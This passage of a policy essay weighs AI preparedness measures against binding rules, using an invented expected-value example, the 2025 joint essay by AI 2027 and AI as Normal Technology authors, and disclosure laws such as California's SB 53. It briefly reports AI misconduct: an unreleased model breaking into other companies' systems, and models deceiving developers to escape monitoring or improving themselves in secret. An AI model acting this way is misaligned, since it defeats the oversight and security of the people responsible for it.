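Both camps could gain from preparation, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units. Preparation costs 1 unit and averts 25% of the loss, or 50 units. Binding rules cost 20 units and avert 90%, or 180 units. A risk skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%, and a concerned person puts it at 40%.

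A policy's value to each of them is the loss it would avert in a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance they assign to catastrophe, minus the policy's cost. For the skeptic, preparation averts an expected loss of 1.5 units (3% of 50) and costs 1, a net gain of 0.5.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Net value at a 3% chance | Net value at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | +0.5 | +19 |
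| Binding rules | −14.6 | +52 |

The skeptic ranks preparation first of the three options, the concerned person ranks it second, and both prefer it to doing nothing. Watney compares this sort of hedge to buying a fire extinguisher when you don't expect your house to burn down. With these costs, preparation is better than nothing for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 2%, and better than binding rules for anyone who puts it below about 15%.

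The skeptic's gain is small, however, and a modest risk of early regulation would wipe it out. If preparation leads to binding rules, the skeptic loses 14.6 instead of gaining 0.5, a difference of 15.1. Each percentage point of that risk lowers the expected gain by about 0.15, so the skeptic should withdraw support once the risk exceeds about 3.3%. Bullock says he can't promise that officials will never abuse new powers. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that the US government often half-reverses its moves to control AI but that "something usually sticks". Those moves were mostly responses to security threats, so we can't infer from them how often preparation alone leads to rules, but a skeptic would need a lot of reassurance to believe the risk is below 3.3%.

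The concerned person worries instead that supporting preparation could mean giving up a campaign for binding rules. The rules are worth 52 and preparation is worth 19, so the concerned person should refuse that trade if the rules had more than about a 37% chance of passing (19 divided by 52). Wiblin does not estimate that chance. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to avoid being blocked in the Senate after the November 2026 elections, but he does not see the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto for sufficiently strong rules. That suggests a chance well below 37% for now, in which case preparation would be worth having even if it meant giving up the campaign. Winter and Bullock don't ask for this trade, since they tell people who want stricter rules to support preparation and keep arguing for more.

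Keeping both people in the agreement is harder than either threshold suggests, because the slide into early rules that the skeptic fears would benefit the concerned person by 33 units. Any safeguard that makes early rules less likely therefore helps the skeptic at the concerned person's expense. If the risk of a slide is low enough to satisfy the skeptic, it adds only about 1 unit to the 19 that the concerned person gets from preparation alone.

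### What the example leaves out

The skeptic in the example is far more worried than the real skeptics in FRI's 2023 exercise, whose median estimate was 0.12%. At that probability, preparation would lose 0.94 units, and the skeptic would reject it. A supporter could reply that human extinction would be much more than 200 times as bad as the cost of preparing for it. That is plainly true, and preparation breaks even at 0.12% if a catastrophe means a loss of about 3,300 units. But if the loss is about 24,000 units, the same calculation favors binding rules, even at the skeptic's probability. Someone who rejects strict rules because the danger is so improbable may notice this and distrust the method when a supporter uses it to argue for preparation.

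The table omits regulation skeptics because they may accept the 40% but disagree about what governments can achieve. If a regulation skeptic thinks binding rules would avert only 10% of the loss, the rules have a net value of −12, while preparation still has a net value of +19. This person could tolerate a 61% risk of a slide, far more than the risk skeptic could. But anyone with so little faith in officials would probably also doubt that preparation averts 25% of the loss, and if it averts only 1%, its net value is negative too.

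Much of that 25% would have to come from what a government does with its new knowledge. Testers who find a dangerous ability prevent nothing unless a company or an official acts on the finding. The example gives preparation a fixed value, as if it worked alone, which leaves out Winter and Bullock's main reason for wanting it, to improve later decisions. After seeing new evidence, the skeptic could conclude that the chance of catastrophe was above 15%, and then both people would want binding rules. The concerned person could also conclude from new evidence that the danger was small.

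The example also leaves out who pays the costs. Taxpayers would fund most of the preparation, while AI companies and their customers would bear much of the cost of binding rules, so a company might oppose a policy that benefits the public. Some disagreements are also about values. Watney distinguishes disputes about which future is coming, which people can hedge against, from conflicts of values, which they have to settle through democratic politics. A different probability estimate will not persuade someone who objects to government control of research as a matter of liberty.

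Finally, the odds of passing binding rules will change. Wiblin guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face to change the president's mind or produce a veto-proof majority, and that political willingness to act could then be ten or a hundred times greater. The chance of strong rules might rise from well below 37% to well above it within days. People concerned about AI risk would then have good reason to abandon any deal that required them to settle for preparation, just when skeptics most feared hasty legislation.

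## What have people with opposed forecasts agreed on?

The skeptic and the concerned person in the worked example are invented, but in 2025 some of the best-known forecasters on each side wrote down what they agreed on. Their list is the best available evidence that people with opposed expectations can support the same measures.

### The joint essay

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its economic effects to build up over decades.

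That July, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint statement based on his conversations there and elsewhere, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

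Their long-range forecasts remained far apart. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubted that a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory, because they thought the systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time.

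Much of the disagreement is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until then, because automating one part of a job usually leaves people with other parts to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their view would have failed if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

On policy, the Asterisk essay's six authors wanted governments to hire people who can follow AI's progress and evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and at the end of training. They called for stronger protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for outside researchers who study model safety. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI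 research improve very rapidly.

The agreement covers more than public spending, because some of these measures are legal duties. The authors wrote that developers "should be required" to be transparent, and whistleblower protection limits what an employer may do. They went further on audits than Winter and Bullock or the Institute for Progress, but did not say who would make companies accept an audit.

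All six thought that current AI systems "should not be allowed" to control critical systems on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. This item is close to a binding rule on conduct, and would restrict how organisations use AI but not what developers may build or release.

The two sides had different reasons for several of these positions, so the essay is a good example of what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. They all thought nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act according to human values and expectations, and that people should not rely on it as their only defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor think controls outside the model will help manage the danger, while the *AI 2027* team expects such controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. The *AI 2027* team wants governments to watch for secret self-improvement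 because it expects self-improvement to bring rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks would probably slow self-improvement, but they still want outsiders to be able to see what is happening.

The essay is weaker evidence about regulation skeptics, because none of them signed it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over the world, but they have never objected to regulation as such, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. The authors also agreed only in general terms. They did not write a bill, set a budget or decide which companies would have to disclose what.

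### How Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same measures

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended most of the shared measures without assuming that a catastrophe was likely. They would reject the worked example's method of multiplying losses by probabilities. They think a good estimate needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they give personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. The hundredfold gap in FRI's 2023 exercise is consistent with this.

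Instead, they would choose policies by two principles. A policy should be robust, meaning it should still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. It should also be acceptable to people with a wide range of values. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to requiring a licence to train AI, but hardly an objection to funding better defences.

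Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They think the danger of AI escaping human control is similar, because research could show whether the risk is real. By contrast, further observation would do little to improve an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, which mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

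They therefore recommend paying for research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, monitoring failures after release, and funding joint studies by researchers who disagree. They acknowledge that some of the monitoring might require regulation. But they expect the two camps' differences to persist, because many of them come from worldviews that evidence is unlikely to change. Such research could settle narrower questions, such as whether AI has helped anyone make a weapon, without resolving the larger disagreement.

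The main part of their programme is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge and capacity that later policies will need, through government expertise, research funding and transparency requirements;
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and a duty to report harmful incidents;
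- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, openly released models and several competing regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs can support them. The joint essay draws mainly on the second and third. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

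They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, bans on open models or export controls on chips. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs will make enforcement ever more intrusive. If only a few companies had powerful models, one flaw could affect everyone who used them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

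In its May 2026 article, AI as Normal Technology argued that such restrictions need a stronger justification if they respond to harms that have not happened yet, if they burden people not directly responsible for the harm, or if a government imposes them through emergency powers or executive orders rather than the normal political process. The article nevertheless calls chip export controls modest, though it doubts they would do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

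### Where the shared list ends

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland work, has less confidence in resilience. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the project, Marsh argues that the US government's two priorities should be to understand what AI companies are doing and to prepare for an agreement with China. Most of the project's staff tentatively agree with him.

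The first priority is compatible with the joint essay. Marsh wants Congress to create a joint select committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to summon the heads of AI companies. He would also bring more specialists into the White House and the Commerce Department, partly through a reserve corps like the one Winter and Bullock suggest. He admits this could backfire, because a more capable government might pass bad regulation or use its expertise to take control of the industry. He considers that risk minor compared with the danger that company leaders will accumulate power in secret. Regulation skeptics share his worry about governments but give it much more weight.

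The two sides disagree about preparing for an agreement with China. Marsh proposes a registry that records where large numbers of AI chips are and who owns them. He also wants the government to develop equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down, a few thousand vetted installers and auditors could fit this equipment and check that it was working. An early agreement could be much smaller, with each country disclosing its progress and letting the other verify its largest data centres.

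Both proposals would fit easily into a preparedness agenda, since a registry is only a database and Marsh is asking for research and planning rather than an immediate limit on training. But they prepare for a form of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls surveillance of data centres increasingly impractical as training becomes cheaper. Marsh argues that today's data centres are large and hot enough for intelligence agencies to find most of them. He too thinks verification will become harder, as computing power spreads and China makes more of its own chips. He concludes that governments should begin at once, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should put their effort elsewhere.

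Whether a measure spends money or imposes duties therefore doesn't determine whether people disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept legal duties of disclosure but object to some kinds of preparation because of what those preparations would make possible. A risk skeptic who is comfortable with funding a testing team might reasonably oppose funding equipment to stop AI training.

Marsh also doubts two measures that the Institute for Progress counts as low-regret. Data centres secure enough to resist foreign governments would make theft less likely, but they might also hide a company's progress, since weak security works a little like transparency. The AI Futures staff disagree about whether chip export controls are good or bad. People who all fear superintelligence can still disagree about whether a policy helps or harms, and a broader coalition would have the same disputes.

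### Why there is no halfway position

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the two sides would find it hard to settle on a compromise such as mild licensing or a short delay. They say each side has a coherent account of how technology affects society, and combining parts of both may produce a position that contradicts itself. In their own account, most benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so governments and organisations have many opportunities to intervene and the speed of laboratory research matters less. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from the laboratory research itself.

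A mild restriction on research might therefore satisfy neither side. It would be too weak to stop a superintelligence and would still concentrate the industry in fewer hands, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Opening up more models would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but it would also put powerful systems beyond anyone's control.

The two sides even have trouble asking each other questions. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and when they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045. The team thinks a good theory should come with a concrete scenario, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can usefully write one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

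For this reason, they care more about agreeing on policy than about sharing beliefs. The joint essay mostly lists measures that each side already wanted in full, so neither had to give up much. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even these relatively easy measures will be hard to achieve, and that if governments can't manage them, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want.

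### Doomers, ethicists and strategists

In an earlier article, *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) sought common ground between a different pair of camps. The "doomers" fear that AI could destroy humanity, and the "ethicists" campaign against harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions for people who label data. The ethicists accused the doomers of distracting attention from harms that were already happening. The doomers often regarded those harms as trivial next to extinction.

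Arnold and Toner suggested that both sides could support more government expertise, better ways to measure AI's abilities and risks, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, and disclosure by companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety. The federal government could begin by buying certain AI systems only if outside auditors had certified them. It could also create a body to supervise the auditors, as it does for firms that audit public companies. Arnold and Toner also wanted the law to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

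Expertise, audits and disclosure appear both here and in the joint essay, which is some evidence that the measures appeal to people with different concerns. But the two lists are not independent, because Arnold and Toner both worked at CSET, which hosted the 2025 workshop.

Arnold and Toner also had a different aim from Winter and Bullock. They wanted doomers and ethicists, who already agreed that governments should regulate AI, to unite against technology companies that were lobbying to prevent it. Winter and Bullock hope to win over people who don't want regulation yet. Both proposals include the same audits and disclosure rules, so a regulation skeptic could fairly ask whether these are an alternative to regulation or the first part of it.

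The disagreement between doomers and ethicists may also be harder to hedge, because it is partly about which harms deserve attention. Both camps can use better measurement to learn how often an AI system discriminates against job applicants, but not how much that matters compared with a small chance of extinction.

The research organisation RAND looked for agreement among strategists. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside it, and if rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough to let them build such a society. A summary from Fudan University describes the framework as centred on "agency and optionality".

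Few people would object to either aim. But Marsh could cite the need for stability to support a treaty with China, and Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the need for human control to support spreading AI widely. Predd and colleagues hope their framework will lead polarised camps to work on concrete strategies, but the old disagreements are likely to return when they do. The joint essay has the advantage of naming measures a government could adopt.

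### The agreement a year later

Some of the six authors' near-term expectations have held up better than others, and some were worded so cautiously that they could hardly turn out wrong. For example, in the Asterisk essay, the authors thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028, and said they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029.

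They predicted more firmly that people would still do most jobs in early 2029. Software provides an early test of this. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that AI already wrote nearly all the code at many companies and teams. They were releasing software moderately faster, but they still needed engineers, and it was unclear whether users were any better off. Narayanan has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it matches what both sides expected before strong AGI.

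The prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 looks worse. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The following week, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Zvi's *AI #196* treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

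If the proof holds, the authors probably underestimated how soon AI would contribute to major discoveries. The proof would not strictly refute them, because Alpöge worked with Claude and mathematics needs no experiments. Narayanan's own team found that AI agents still lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, although he thought they might soon overcome this.

The shared forecast about strong AGI has held up worst. All six had expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier and could no longer confidently say that. Narayanan saw no sign that strong AGI was close. The workshop had found, surprisingly, that the two sides expected much the same in the near term, but that agreement lasted little more than a year.

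Neither side appears to have withdrawn from the policy agreement, which does not depend on that forecast. In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology still listed transparency, auditing and safe harbours for researchers as common ground, and complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on them. Companies have since begun to help outsiders watch for secret progress. METR's report on Anthropic gave outsiders a partial view of the company's research. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also published figures on how well its base models predict text, and proposes using them to track the pace of progress. All of these steps were voluntary, whereas the joint essay called for transparency to be required.

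The *AI 2027* team has asked for far more than the shared list. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future they recommend rather than predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Narayanan and Kapoor might like one part of the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*. Under it, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which would reduce the concentration of power that worries both sides. But the plan's delay depends on the kind of international control that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unworkable.

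Narayanan has moved a little in the other direction. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the normal technology view "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through AI that improves itself. In his September note, he added that fully autonomous self-improvement could upset the balance of control between humans and AI. He called it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the computing power used in training.

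This is a notable concession from someone who has usually wanted governments to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Marsh likewise regards the automation of AI research as the core problem. The joint essay did not propose binding rules on developers' conduct, and a law against removing people from AI research would be one. But Narayanan has not said what such a law should require, and he expects human bottlenecks to remain even after AI can do every well-defined research task. He could therefore support a limit that he thinks companies are nowhere near reaching, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues would want one that slows companies down well before that point.

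## Is gathering information already a form of regulation?

The joint essay's six authors included no regulation skeptics, so they could call for compulsory transparency without deciding whether it counts as regulation. Anyone who wants skeptics to join the agreement has to decide that question. Winter and Bullock's agenda includes several legal duties, and a skeptic may reasonably think that regulation means imposing legal duties on companies.

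### Narrow and broad definitions

In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the legal scholar Julia Black surveyed how academics and governments use the word "regulation" and found "definitional chaos". Many people define regulation narrowly, as the state making legal rules and punishing those who break them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a similar definition that covers all the legal instruments by which governments impose obligations or constraints on the private sector.

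Black's own definition is much broader. She defines regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to change other people's behaviour, according to some standard or purpose, to bring about a broadly identified outcome. The attempt has to be deliberate, so market forces and social customs don't count, but it need not involve the law or be made by a government.

The table applies both definitions to six measures from the preparedness agenda.

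| Measure | Narrow: legal commands backed by sanctions | Broad: sustained attempts to change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring experts | No | No, because it changes the government and not the companies |
| Voluntary testing | No | Yes, if the testers want companies to fix what they find |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, it bans retaliation | Yes |
| Reporting requirements | Yes, companies must inform officials | Yes, if officials also want safer models |
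| Transparency requirements | Yes, companies must publish | Yes, if the aim is to make companies more careful |
| Compulsory audits | Yes | Yes |

The last four measures count as regulation even on the narrow definition, because a duty to file a report is a legal command. Such a duty differs from a licensing requirement only in what it commands. Supporters of disclosure laws sometimes talk as if only a very loose definition of regulation would include these measures.

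The broad definition covers too much to be a useful test of what a regulation skeptic should oppose. It includes testing by a private group such as METR when the group hopes to make companies more careful. It also includes the voluntary industry standards that Thierer recommends as an alternative to government rules.

Black discusses a more helpful approach from cybernetics, the study of control systems, in which control requires setting a standard, gathering information and changing behaviour. A simple reporting requirement involves only gathering information. An auditor who judges whether a safety plan is adequate also needs a standard of adequacy, and the company has to change the plan if the plan falls short. Audits therefore come much closer to control than reporting requirements do, although both are legal duties.

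### How disclosure changes conduct

A disclosure law can affect how companies build AI even if it has no rules about building it, for example by making their promises enforceable. Before California passed SB 53, the leading developers had already published frameworks for managing extreme risks, but they could abandon them without breaking any law written specifically to enforce them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish such a framework, implement it and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

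California's law requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version of the framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to keep their promises but also to promise less, because a company that commits itself to a specific safeguard takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

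Disclosures can also become evidence in lawsuits. Suppose a company reports in a published risk assessment that its model could help hackers attack hospitals, and a hacker later uses the model to do so. A hospital suing for negligence could use the assessment to help prove that the company knew about the danger. SB 53 exempts the confidential reports that companies send to the state from California's public records law, but a plaintiff could still ask a court to make the company produce its own copies. The prospect of a lawsuit might lead the company to fix the problem before release, but it might also lead the company's lawyers to discourage tests that could produce embarrassing results.

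Finally, a company that knows what officials will measure may try to do well on it. If officials ask every few months whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company has good reason to work on that danger. This is useful if the test is good, but if the test is too narrow, the company may train the model to pass it and neglect dangers that nobody asks about.

The same can happen with the thresholds that determine who has to report. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine AI frameworks, the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above that line in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so these counts may be too low. A developer just below the line could avoid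 the reporting duties by training its next model more efficiently instead of on a larger scale.

These effects weaken the claim that companies remain free to build and release what they like, because some choices become more expensive or embarrassing even though they remain legal. Supporters of disclosure usually want this. A committee analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". That is an aim to change behaviour, so it fits Black's definition.

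### The Biden administration's reporting rule

The US government came close to adopting a simple reporting requirement in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect information about the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

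The rule would have applied to anyone planning, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a certain size. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds and that all of them had ample resources.

Every quarter, each company would have emailed BIS about its plans. Winter and Bullock treat this email as essentially the whole burden, but it was only the first step. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover

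- what the company was training or planning to train, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of its safety tests, and what it had done in response;
- anything else about the model's safety or reliability, or about risks to national security.

If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have had seven days to reply unless it got an extension. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

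BIS estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year across the industry. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each, roughly half a full-time job, for the five that Winter and Bullock expected. This is a small cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so Winter and Bullock are right that the burden was light. But their description leaves out most of the work and the open-ended questions, which are the parts a regulation skeptic would care about most.

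The rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no safety standard and gave the bureau no power to delay a model. In cybernetic terms, it only gathered information. But in its announcement, BIS called the information vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". It also explained in the proposal that the information would help the government decide whether it needed to act to make AI products safer. Skeptics could fairly conclude that BIS saw reporting as preparation for further intervention, although the rule did not authorise any.

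### Two objections to the rule

BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information, including for studies of industry's capacity to support national defence. BIS argued that because makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI, the government needed to know which models existed, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

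According to Winter and Bullock, some conservatives objected to this use of the Act. The wording of section 705 favours BIS, because it lets the president judge what information is necessary or appropriate, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and some work on critical infrastructure. But the information must serve the Act's purposes. A critic could argue that indefinite quarterly reporting on the safety of commercial products goes well beyond a study of what industry can supply to the armed forces.

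No court had to settle the question, because the government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

Winter and Bullock note that none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea of reporting during the public consultation, so the rule's end doesn't amount to a rejection of reporting itself. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often, and stressed that the government had to keep the information secure. The companies may have wanted to sound cooperative, but they passed up an easy opportunity to object.

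Congress could answer the legal objection by passing a law that authorises the reports, as the FRONTIER Act would for serious incidents. People who mainly object to presidents making policy without Congress could consistently support the same questions in a statute, because their main problem was the use of the Defense Production Act. A new law would not satisfy people who saw that as a minor problem and don't want the government to have the information at all, because they expect officials to leak it or use it to justify stricter rules.

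### California, New York and the European Union

While the federal proposal was failing, two states wrote disclosure laws. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on the developers of powerful models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can fulfil them. Companies have to comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code.

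| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the European AI Office |
| Information for the public | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework, possibly as a summary |
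| Information for officials | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, and in some cases the full framework and reports on particular models |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
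| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the Code, but fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California makes companies publish some trivial facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it has to describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

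Under California's SB 53, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. This helps explain why the law would not have required OpenAI to report that an unreleased model had broken into other companies' systems. A developer does have to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

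The legislature weakened the law before passing it. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also moved risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally from public documents to confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may well deter companies more than the fine does.

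New York's RAISE Act became more like California's SB 53 as it went through the legislature. According to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections. California also considered mandatory evaluations and then removed them, so both states now let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires outside evaluations, so the state laws are no longer all limited to disclosure.

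The European rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The fines can also be much larger. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 3% of that, or $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The European rules also differ in kind, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from attack, as well as report incidents. A developer that reported a serious risk to the European AI Office but did nothing about it could still be breaking the law. The Code also commits its signatories to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators, so describing the Code as an information law is only partly accurate.

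### The case against calling disclosure harmless

A regulation skeptic can first point to the burden of compliance. The hours in the BIS estimate were modest, but companies now face several laws at once. If attackers seriously breached a developer's systems and caused enough harm to trigger all three laws, the developer might have 72 hours to report to New York, five days to report to the EU and 15 days to report to California. Its lawyers would have to check three definitions of an incident while its engineers were still dealing with the attack. Winter and Bullock recognise this problem and support state laws only if they are similar enough to avoid a costly patchwork. Whether Congress should replace the state laws is a separate dispute.

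The thresholds protect most small companies from these costs for now. But a legislature could lower the thresholds, and a cost that is minor for a company the size of OpenAI might be serious for a startup. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need more legislation.

The strongest constitutional argument against disclosure laws is that they compel speech. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have given governments some freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, but less freedom to make them state opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online companies assess and report the risk of children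 seeing harmful material. The court thought the state was making companies give opinions about other people's lawful speech.

Well-informed people disagree widely about how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so that likelihood is not a plain fact in the way the model's release date is. A company could argue that California is forcing it to take a public position in this debate and to describe its own product as potentially deadly.

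The argument is weaker against AI laws than against the law in *NetChoice*. The judges there suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, and SB 53 mostly covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not unpopular opinions. It also lets companies reach their own conclusions about the risk. The argument is weakest against incident reports, which mainly describe past events. Protecting whistleblowers raises little difficulty of this kind, because it lets people speak who might otherwise stay silent.

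### The case for treating disclosure differently

Supporters can reply that these laws leave the most important decisions to companies. The laws do not let officials in California or New York refuse permission to train or release a model. A company that has followed its own framework may release a model on the same day it publishes an alarming assessment of the model's risks. Regulation skeptics object to licences because slow, badly informed or overly cautious officials might block useful products, and these laws give officials no power to do that.

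Developers were also already doing most of the work. California's legislators noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, but that their reporting was inconsistent. CSIS likewise finds that the state bills that became law mostly resembled existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. Such a law puts the most pressure on a company that would rather publish less than its competitors.

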